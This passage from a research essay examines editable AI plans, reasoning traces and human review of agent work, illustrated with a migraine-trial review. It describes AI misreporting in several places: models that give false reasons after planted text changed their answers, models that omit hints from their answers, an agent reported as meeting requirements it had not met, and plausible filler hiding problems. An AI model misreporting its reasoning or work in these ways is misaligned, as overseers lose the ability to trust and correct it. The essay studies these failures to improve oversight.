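That difference came to light because an interviewer was asking the executive about it. In everyday use, GroundWork would have no interviewer, so the model would keep labelling pieces by Toulmin's definitions while the executive read them differently, with no obvious occasion for the difference to come up.

People at the museum had their own interests, so they had reason to complain when an arrangement didn't suit them. A language model has no comparable stake in the migraine review. If a field doesn't suit the case, the model may point this out, especially if instructed to, but it can also fill the field with plausible text. The completed form can then hide a problem that a blank field or an angry letter would have revealed.

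The older drug's trial, with 48 patients, fails the filter. The statistician might be happy to lose it, but the doctor set the minimum at 50 to keep trials like this one. A rule like GroundWork's, under which only people can accept the model's proposals, wouldn't help if the agent dropped the trial without proposing it first.

A better form of the plan would require the agent to list cases that don't fit neatly, such as every trial that came within ten patients of the minimum, with the drug it tested. Software could block work on the summary until the list exists, and the model could add a note that the 48-patient trial is the only recent one of the older drug. Noticing these cases would then be part of the agent's job and wouldn't depend on the model volunteering a concern.

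People would still have to negotiate. A model could suggest a compromise, such as including the trial in the summary but leaving it out of the combined estimate. But it has no authority to decide whether the doctor's reason outweighs the statistician's, and if each of them asks their own assistant, they may get two sensible answers that conflict. Once they have decided, one of them has to change the plan, as Grinnell could change his instructions to collectors. Otherwise, the next agent will drop another 48-patient trial for the same reason.

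## Whether an edit to the document changes what the model does

Correcting the migraine plan helps the next agent only if that agent works from the plan. Editable AI outputs depend on this premise: the document is what the model works from, so changing the document changes the work. The premise combines three claims, and each can be false while the others are true:

- **The model reads the edit.** The software puts the 50 into the model's context.
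- **The model acts on the edit.** The agent includes a trial with 64 patients that it would otherwise have left out. Uptake is the degree to which a person's edit changes what the model does next.
- **The document records what drives the model's behaviour.** If the record says that the agent left out a trial because it was too small, its size was the real reason. Faithfulness is the degree to which a written account matches the process that produced the answer.

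Anyone who can inspect the context can check the claim about reading. Checking the other two requires experiments in which researchers change a text and observe how the model's work changes, if at all.

### What an edit can reach

Since a language model writes one token at a time, the probability of its whole output is a product, in which x is the text it starts with and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens it writes:

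P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) also defines written reasoning as a process in which each new piece depends on the input, the earlier outputs and the earlier reasoning. An edit can therefore change the probabilities of tokens the model has not yet written, but it leaves the rest of the existing text unchanged.

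Suppose again that a minimum of 100 lets in 14 migraine trials and a minimum of 50 lets in 22. The effect of typing 50 in step 3 depends on how far the agent has got:

| When the person types 50 | What the context already contains | What happens if the agent just continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The plan | It selects 22 trials, if it follows the plan |
| After step 4 | The plan, a list of 14 trials and their data | It may combine the data from those 14 trials |
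| After step 6 | All of that and the finished summary | Nothing, because the work is over |

The edit after step 4 causes the most trouble. The plan now sets the minimum at 50 patients, but the agent made its list of trials when the minimum was 100. It might notice the mismatch and go back to step 3. It might also write "this review covers trials with at least 50 patients" and then report on only 14 of the 22. In that case, the edit would change how the review is described but not which trials it covers.

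The list of 14 trials is stale because it still matches the old plan. Software can fix this by running the agent again from the edited step. *Project Ariadne* (2026) tests agents this way, replacing one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and then having the agent regenerate all the later steps and the answer. In the migraine review, the agent could keep its search results from steps 1 and 2 and redo the rest.

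A model can write two different summaries from the same plan, so to see what an edit alone did, someone would have to run the model several times on both the original and the edited plan.

Older copies of the plan that remain in the context cause a different problem. A model will often treat the newest version as the current one, but the older text, including any message about why 100 was sensible, is still part of its input.

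### Choosing what the model reads

One remedy is to let people remove old text from the context. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixed-Initiative Context* that chat systems usually pass the whole conversation to the model in order, including abandoned ideas. A person can ask the model to ignore something, but can't easily tell whether it has.

The prototype, Contextify, shows each message as a box on a map. People can edit a message, exclude it without deleting it, or start a branch that inherits the earlier conversation but stays separate from other branches. The AI can suggest a new branch or a return to the main one, and the person decides whether to accept. Someone reviewing migraine trials could exclude the exchange about 100 and keep everything else.

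In an exploratory study by Li and colleagues, six people spent 15 minutes designing a product with Contextify and 15 minutes designing another with ChatGPT. Some participants wanted to manage the context themselves, but three preferred to leave most of that to the AI. Seeing the context seemed to matter more to people's sense of control than being able to change it. One participant said, "I can tell which information is inside the context window and which is not."

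This supports only the claim about reading. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people who control what goes into the context still can't see which parts of it the model uses. They also didn't measure whether excluding messages improved the results. A model can't use a message it never receives, but a later message may repeat a number from the excluded one.

### How closely agents follow a plan

In *From Plan to Action* (2026), Liu, Dehghan and colleagues analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an agent that fixes reported bugs in real software. Its standard plan is to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and test the change. The runs used four language models and eight versions of the instructions. One version had no plan, one repeated the standard plan every five actions, and others removed, added or moved a step.

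When a step was removed from the plan, the models took that step less often, but they still sometimes took it. For example, when the plan left out writing a test that reproduces the bug, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote such a test less consistently than they did with no plan.

Moving a step also had a limited effect. One version told the agents to change the code first and write the test afterwards. Devstral-small tended to write the test first anyway. DeepSeek-V3 often changed the code first, as instructed, but it also tended to do that when it wasn't given a plan. Liu and colleagues conclude that a plan works best when it matches how a model already approaches the task. They suspect that these habits come from training, but their experiment couldn't establish this.

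All four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan less closely than the other models did, yet its performance dropped a lot when the researchers removed it. A plan can therefore help an agent that doesn't carry out every step in order.

Incomplete plans sometimes led to worse results than no plan. That result is hard to interpret for DeepSeek-R1, because the model produced badly formatted commands in 349 runs without the reproduction step. Repeating the plan every five actions helped all four models fix more bugs, perhaps because the original instructions have less influence as the context fills with code and error messages.

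Changing 100 to 50 should be easier for an agent to follow than a new order of steps, because it only changes a value in a step the agent was going to carry out anyway. Liu and colleagues didn't test changes like that, so this is a guess. Their results suggest checking more carefully when an edit goes against what the agent would normally do. Reminders could also help with old copies of the migraine plan, if the software repeats the current version.

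### Editing the reasoning before the answer

Some systems let people edit the model's reasoning as well as its plan. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, an interface for DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Hippo shows the reasoning as a tree of topics. People can edit, add, delete or regenerate any part, and Hippo pauses at assumptions they might want to clarify. It then puts the edited text where the model's reasoning normally goes, and DeepSeek-R1 writes its answer from there.

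Sixteen people used Hippo for one everyday moral dilemma and a plain-text version for another. One dilemma was whether to take over the finances of ageing parents who didn't want help. People could edit the reasoning in both versions, so the study compared two ways of presenting editable reasoning. The table gives average ratings out of 7:

| Statement | Plain text | Hippo | Statistically significant? |
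|---|---|---|---|
| I could easily control the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | Yes |
| I could make sense of its topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | Yes |
| I was aware of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | Yes |
| I feel confident about my decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | Yes |
| I gained useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | No |
| I am satisfied with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | No |

People rarely edited the reasoning unless Hippo prompted them with a question. With plain text, only four of the 16 participants added their own experiences or opinions. One said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Letting people edit a text may therefore achieve little unless something shows them which parts are worth editing.

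At least one edit seemed to affect the model's answer. A person added that a friend tended to "gaslight a little", and the answer included advice on what to do if the friend did so. But Pang and colleagues didn't compare answers generated with and without the same edit, so they didn't measure the effect of edits directly. The ratings show that people felt more in control with Hippo, but they don't show whether people's edits had more effect.

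### When models follow a planted reason

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, did make that comparison, though they made the edits themselves. They used three open-weight models, whose published form lets researchers change the reasoning directly. They asked the models for lists of five things, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century, and chose 50 questions for which one item, such as Einstein, nearly always appeared.

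The researchers then inserted into the model's reasoning a reason for omitting that item. Some reasons were mild, for example that pseudoscientific groups had exploited Einstein's name. Others were hostile, such as a declared hatred of humans. Whatever the model answered, they then asked it why it hadn't mentioned the item.

| Result | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item appears with no inserted reason | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
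| Item appears after a mild reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Item appears after a hostile reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Model admits to the mild reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |
| Model admits to the hostile reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |

The inserted text frequently changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations for those answers were often wrong. For example, a model that left out Einstein because of the inserted text might say that it wanted a wider range of fields.

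The location of the text also mattered. In a smaller test, the model attributed the omission to the user when Hao and colleagues put the instruction in the user's message, but treated it as its own decision when they put the same instruction in its reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that models had only a slight ability to detect changes to their reasoning and struggled to identify what had changed. If an agent needs to know that a person insisted on 50, the person should put the number in the plan or a message, not in the agent's reasoning.

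Other edits have much less effect. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight models on maths, science and logic problems that all of them had already solved. They interrupted each model's reasoning at five points and inserted text such as a false mathematical fact, a wrong step or an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. The models then continued eight times from each altered text and usually still reached the right answer, although early changes did more damage than late ones.

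The most likely explanation for the difference is the kind of question asked. No fact settles which five scientists were greatest, so the inserted reason could determine the answer. A maths problem gives the model other information it can use to detect a mistake. The two studies also used different models and methods, so this explanation is only plausible.

If it is right, a new preference should have more effect than a new fact that conflicts with the rest of the context. Suppose the person changes a trial's size from 64 to 164 in the record while the agent is still working. If the paper in the agent's context says 64, the agent may go back to 64. That would be useful if the person had mistyped, but the same tendency could undo a correction if the agent had misread the paper.

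Even paraphrasing the reasoning lowered accuracy, which von Recum and colleagues link to the loss of expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". Someone who tidies a rambling record before the agent continues could therefore make the agent's work slightly worse.

### What the reasoning leaves out

A text can affect a model's answer and still leave out other things that affect it. Researchers often test for such omissions with hints. They give a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a note suggesting that the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

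Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that the rate at which reasoning models mentioned the planted hints they had used was often below 20%, as summarised in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found misleading reasoning in response to ordinary questions without planted hints, though less often in models trained to reason before answering.

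Newer open-weight models did better in *Lie to Me* (2026), where their reasoning was judged faithful in 69.7% or 82.6% of cases, depending on the automatic method used. Many models also mentioned the hint in their reasoning but left it out of the answer, so a page that shows only the answer would hide it. By a rough keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers.

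Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint makes an account incomplete rather than unfaithful. Any short account of what happens inside a model has to omit something. In some settings, models mentioned up to 90% of hints when the researchers let them generate more text. I think the distinction is right, but it doesn't much help someone trying to control a model by editing its account, because they can't edit a reason the account omits.

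Suppose an agent chose 100 because many reviews in its training data used that number, but the only reason it recorded was that small trials are unreliable. If a person deletes that reason, the agent may still choose 100.

### When the model needs its notes

Written reasoning is more likely to affect the answer when the model couldn't easily get the answer without it. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes reasoning that is part of the computation from reasoning that justifies an answer afterwards. Researchers can test for the difference by cutting the text short or altering a step. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that text.

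*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses a similar test, inserting errors and checking whether they carry through to the answer. It argues that the role of the text depends on how difficult the task is. This may help explain why the models in von Recum and colleagues' study recovered so well, since they could already solve every problem.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, treats written reasoning more as a scratchpad for tasks that require planning or remembering a sequence of steps than as a story about how the model thinks. Its experiments suggest that this text may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, even though it leaves things out.

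The record of the migraine review includes the figures the agent extracted from 22 trials and a paragraph about why small trials are unreliable. The agent needs the figures to combine results in step 5, so changing one before then should change the estimate. It can do that calculation without the paragraph, though editing the paragraph might affect later choices.

### One number and the sentences that depend on it

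When a person edits a draft, their change is already in the text, but the model may not update everything else that depends on it. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tested this with artificial research papers. In one, an edit changed the number of documents in a dataset from 215 to 80. The model had to change other mentions of 215 and phrases such as "neither tiny nor sprawling", which no longer suited the dataset.

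Models updated nearly all the repeated numbers and standard labels. Of 461 sentences with looser wording, the best of five systems, which used Claude Opus 4.7, corrected 70.5% and the worst corrected 14.8%. Another language model did much of the marking, and its marks closely matched a person's on a small sample.

Asking Claude Opus 4.7 to write a short plan before editing lowered its score to 55.5%. Kruthof suggests that the plan may have listed the wrong sentences or made the model too cautious, but didn't test these explanations. Either explanation would be a reason not to assume that an AI's list of necessary changes is complete.

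The migraine summary could have the same problem. After the minimum drops to 50, a sentence calling the evidence "a handful of large trials" may be wrong, and searching for "100" won't find it. The papers in the test were about machine learning, so the rates may differ in medicine.

### Changes nobody asked for

A model can also make the requested change but damage something else. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including recipes, accounts and music. They used pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type, then merged them back. After ten such pairs, a perfect model would have restored the original document.

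| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% |

About 80% of the damage came from occasional failures that each lowered the score by at least ten points in one pair of edits, rather than from a steady build-up of small mistakes. In weaker models, much of the damage was missing content. The strongest models mostly kept the content but introduced errors into it, which are probably harder for a person to notice.

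After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from the context raised its final score from 71.5% to 77.8%, which supports Li and colleagues' case for letting people exclude old material. Basic tools for editing files and running code didn't help GPT-5.4, which scored 68.3% with them.

These edits were much larger than changing 100 to 50, and the models date from March 2026 or earlier. Such scores can also improve quickly, as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 shows. Laban and colleagues tested versions of the two models that were 16 months apart.

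*DoGBench* (2026) reports more favourable results. Of 1,267 sets of changes that agents made to software documentation, only 0.2% included edits to unrelated files or topics, though 6.1% included invented content. Each agent did one job instead of 20 in a row and submitted changes to existing files. Unrequested changes therefore seem to depend a good deal on how the model edits, which is another reason for an agent to change only step 3.

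Some failures happen when the model writes its changes to the file. *Parthenon Law* (2026), which describes an agent for legal work, reports that planned sections disappeared when models rewrote long drafts. *WordInferBench* (2026) describes agents that incorrectly edited the code inside a Word file, which could make Word reject the file or silently discard the changes. Neither gives a rate for these failures, but both are reasons to compare the saved document with the previous version. An agent that rewrites the migraine plan ten times could easily lose the person's 50, and the next agent would then act on the wrong plan even if it followed the file exactly.

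### Specifications, plans and records

None of these experiments made the same edit in a specification, a plan and a record of reasoning, so any ranking of the three is partly inferred. Edits to an executable specification, which a program runs directly, should be the most likely to take effect. If a program filters trials by a minimum number of patients, setting that minimum to 50 selects the same 22 trials every time, whatever the model would have chosen. The model may still have to find each trial's size, and someone has to decide which patients count toward it.

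Laban and colleagues' results for Python are encouraging for this kind of document because Python was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models, 17 of 19, kept the content almost perfectly intact. This shows that models can edit code without damaging it, but it doesn't test whether they carry out a specification.

Plans probably come next. Agents respond to them but can skip or reorder steps, and an edit made halfway through may leave behind work based on the old plan. Edits should work best when the person makes them before the run and the software keeps the current version of the plan in the context.

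Edits to records of reasoning have the least predictable effects. Hao and colleagues changed most answers by inserting one reason, while von Recum and colleagues inserted outright errors, which usually had no effect. Someone who finds a mistake in a record will usually do better by correcting the plan or the extracted data and running the agent again from that step.

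## Whether people find the errors in a document they can inspect

People have to find the errors in a plan or record before they can correct them. Software can make a document inspectable by letting people open and edit it, but they may not read it, and those who do may miss its errors or repair them incorrectly.

Suppose again that a minimum of 100 patients would exclude every trial of the older migraine drug. The person might approve the plan without opening it. They might read step 3 and think 100 sounds sensible. Or they might see the problem but lower the minimum only to 60, when the drug's trials had about 50 patients each. In all three cases, the summary would still omit the drug even though the person could have edited the plan.

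### What people say about checking, and what they do

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of those who answered a question about checking AI output, about 75% said they checked it at least some of the time, which could include people who check one answer in twenty.

In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked 1,501 UK adults to edit AI-written paragraphs on political questions until the text reflected their own opinion. Participants changed the paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were small. Some who left it unchanged may have read it carefully and agreed with it.

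Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude. When Claude produced a document, a piece of code or something similar, people were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, but 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. Anthropic suggests that a polished result may look finished, but also that people may test it elsewhere, which the conversations wouldn't show. Researchers need to know where the errors are to measure whether people miss them.

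### Plans that looked right

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent that planned six everyday tasks and then carried them out one action at a time. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo in a simulation, so no real money was involved. Three of the six plans were flawed.

The four groups had 60 to 64 participants each. One group accepted whatever the agent planned and did. A second could edit the plan by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps. A third couldn't edit the plan but supervised its execution, approving each action, giving feedback or choosing a different action. The fourth could edit the plan and also supervised its execution.

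Everyone also said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted this trust as well placed if the person trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted any other. The table gives the range of group averages for trust, then the share of correct results in each group:

| Task | Original plan | Trust well placed | Correct: no involvement | Correct: plan editing | Correct: supervision | Correct: both |
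|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Change alarms | Sound | 80–97% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 82–90% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 75–85% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

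People seem to have trusted nearly every plan. In the two groups that couldn't edit, trust averaged about 87% for both flawed and sound plans. The groups that could edit were no better at distinguishing flawed plans from sound ones, although 104 of their 121 members changed at least one plan.

In the currency task, the person wanted to buy euros and sell dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent carried out only one action per step, so it always skipped one. Splitting the step would have fixed this. People had to know how the agent worked to see the flaw, and knowing about currency didn't help. A tutorial had explained the one-action rule, but few people applied it. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

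All three sound plans also got lower average quality ratings when people could edit them. The alarm plan's rating fell from 5.0 out of 5 to 4.3 in the group that only edited, and that group got the alarms right 75% of the time, compared with 95% when people weren't involved. This is a guess, but people may have removed details that the agent needed, since they used the delete button 394 times and the add button 183 times.

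The trust figures exaggerate the problem in one respect. The researchers rated the credit card plan as flawed, but the agent got the right result from it 78% of the time, so trusting it wasn't foolish. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent usually went on to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so even someone who read the plan perfectly could have ended up with the wrong trip. Supervising the execution significantly improved the results for that task, though most people who supervised it still missed the mistake.

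GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and a current one would probably not combine the two currency transactions. But people may not have become any better at distrusting a plan that looks tidy.

### Checking an agent's finished work

Many people will review an agent's work only after it has finished. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of such review with a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

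One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. For six people, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of them noticed, and those three still didn't get the right answer.

The second study compared three summaries of what the agent had done: a flowchart, a text with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. They spent an average of about seven, five and nine minutes respectively on those answers, including time spent thinking aloud. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Several people accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan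 seem logical".

In the third study, the researchers combined the list with links into the agent's full record and compared this display with the record alone. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, but the study was too small for this difference to be meaningful. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display. People who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. But people who missed an error were also more confident with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the agent hadn't met it.

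Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a better result with a diagram in *From Review to Reuse*. Their software turns an agent's finished run into an editable chart of its steps and the information passed between them. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed runs, and they judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with both the chat and the chart, compared with 7 of 23 with only the chat.

The chart helped most when information had gone to the wrong place. In one task, a badly worded prompt sent relevant news articles to a spreadsheet and irrelevant ones to the team's chat channel, when it should have been the other way round. Five of six people caught this with the chart and one of six without it. In another task, the agent had accepted a fictional town in a job applicant's CV as a place in Europe. Three of six people caught that with the chart and two of six without it.

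This may explain why a diagram did well in one study and badly in the other. A chart of the migraine review could show that the agent never used its list of duplicate trials, but not that it had misread a figure in one of the papers.

In Wu and colleagues' study, people who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared it with other evidence, such as the prompt or the input files, were right in 17 of 23. People chose their own methods, so the more careful ones may have done more checking. Every run also contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have had a perfect score.

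### Why editing can fail as a check

People tend to stay close to a draft they are given, as the professional translators did when they corrected machine drafts. Someone who reads "at least 100 patients" will probably ask whether 100 is too high before asking whether the review needs a minimum at all. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study had a similar complaint about an agent's citations: "We can only validate by the path they go through."

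Drawing on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions, *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how this happens when people write with AI suggestions. People often read the suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, then developed the ideas the AI had suggested. They didn't notice this influence and felt in full control because, in principle, they could always edit the final text.

Fluent text also makes it easy to overlook what is missing, as Norman warned about representations in general. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

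Inspecting a document also takes time. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) found that most of the research agents it tested in 2025 wrote reports averaging more than 10,000 characters, and three agents averaged several tens of thousands. A 50,000-character report in English has roughly 8,000 words and takes about half an hour to read, not counting time spent checking its sources. An agent can easily double the length of a report, but the reader then has twice as much to check.

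### When the draft changes the reader's mind

People often find errors by comparing a draft with what they already think. That works less well if the draft changes what they think.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

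*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people, most of whom were unaware of the bias. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people before or after they wrote didn't prevent the shift. The suggestions also had more effect than reading ready-made arguments, perhaps because people persuade themselves when they write an argument out.

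A draft can also weaken an opinion. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that, in essays about whether money leads to happiness, extensive use of AI was associated with a 68.9% increase in the share that took neither side, as classified by a language model. The writers' own views may not have changed, since the finding is only about the text.

None of the participants in these experiments were reviewing a research plan, and in the two experiments that measured attitudes, the researchers had deliberately biased the assistant. Still, the same thing could happen with the migraine plan. Someone with no opinion about small trials might read the agent's explanation of why they are unreliable and come to agree with a minimum of 100. The agent may be right and the person may have learned something, but they would no longer be an independent check on that number.

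### When a review is worth the time

A review step pays for itself when:

chance of a serious error × chance of finding it × loss avoided > cost of reading

All the chances and losses in this example are invented. The loss avoided is the time that later corrections would take. A 40-page report of about 20,000 words takes 80 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Checking it against its sources might take four hours.

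| | Six-step plan | 40-page report, read once | 40-page report, checked against sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious error | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of finding it | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Loss avoided | 300 minutes | 600 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Expected benefit | 18 minutes | 24 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Cost of reading | 3 minutes | 80 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Worth it? | Yes | No | No |

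Reviewing the plan takes three minutes and saves 18 on average (0.2 × 0.3 × 300). It would break even if the reader found only 5% of the errors. Checking the report against its sources breaks even when the loss reaches 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours. The loss is well above that for a summary that doctors will use to choose treatments, but probably not for one written for a reading group.

As with the threshold for acting or asking, much depends on how often people notice mistakes. The formula also leaves out the damage reviewers do. If a reviewer spoils one sound plan in ten, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × 300, or 24 minutes, which is more than the 18 minutes gained. The results of He and colleagues suggest that this is a real risk, at least when people edit in an unfamiliar format.

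### Ways to make checking work better

The calculation supports reviewing short plans early, but the experimental evidence is mixed. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, letting people edit the plan significantly improved the results for one task with a flawed plan and significantly worsened them for one with a sound plan. He et al. suggest showing the action the agent would take beside each step, so that people can see what an edit will do, but they haven't tested this. None of these studies compared how often people catch the same mistake in a plan and in the finished report. An early review also can't catch a figure the agent misreads later.

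Marking changes should reduce the amount people have to read. The closest evidence is *AnchoredAI* (2025), which compared AI comments attached to exact passages with the same kind of help in a chat. With attached comments, people made more selective edits, pasted in fewer words and felt more in control, while the quality of their revisions was about the same. That supports keeping edits small, but it doesn't show that people find more errors. Marking changes also won't reveal anything missing from both versions.

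Links to sources make cross-checking quicker, and cross-checking was associated with much better judgements in Wu and colleagues' study. But in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, a display with many links saved time without helping people find more errors. Links lead only to pages the agent used, so they don't help with a trial the agent never found. Readers also have to know enough to see that a source doesn't fit, like the navigators who checked the kind of work they had once done themselves.

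Asking people questions about a plan might get them to think before they approve it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks. For each task, people saw an AI's plan, usually with six steps, and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. After people gave a first opinion, the software asked one group what the plan assumed, a second group what would happen if the plan's most important step changed or failed, and a third group both questions. It asked a fourth group neither question.

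People asked to think about assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than people asked the what-if question, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that assumption questions worked best. However, the questions didn't work significantly better than asking nothing. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, assumption questions were associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than no questions. Because the two analyses point in opposite directions, the study is weak support for adding such questions to a plan.

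Earlier work on simpler decisions was more encouraging. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people think harder about an AI's suggestion reduced their overreliance on it more than just showing them an explanation did. The most effective versions were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

Ghosh and colleagues asked their questions after people had seen the plan, so it could already have influenced them. Another option is to have people commit to a view first. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about 33% of the time. This figure alone doesn't show how often they would have agreed with the AI if they had seen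 its answer first.

The political writers who edited so little had also committed themselves to a view before they saw the AI's paragraph, by rating their agreement and writing a full paragraph of their own. Having a view doesn't make people compare it closely with the text in front of them, so the comparison may need to be easier. For example, before opening the migraine plan, the person could write down three trials that the review ought to include. If one of them is missing from the agent's list, the person has found a problem without having to judge whether 100 sounds sensible. None of these experiments tested this approach.
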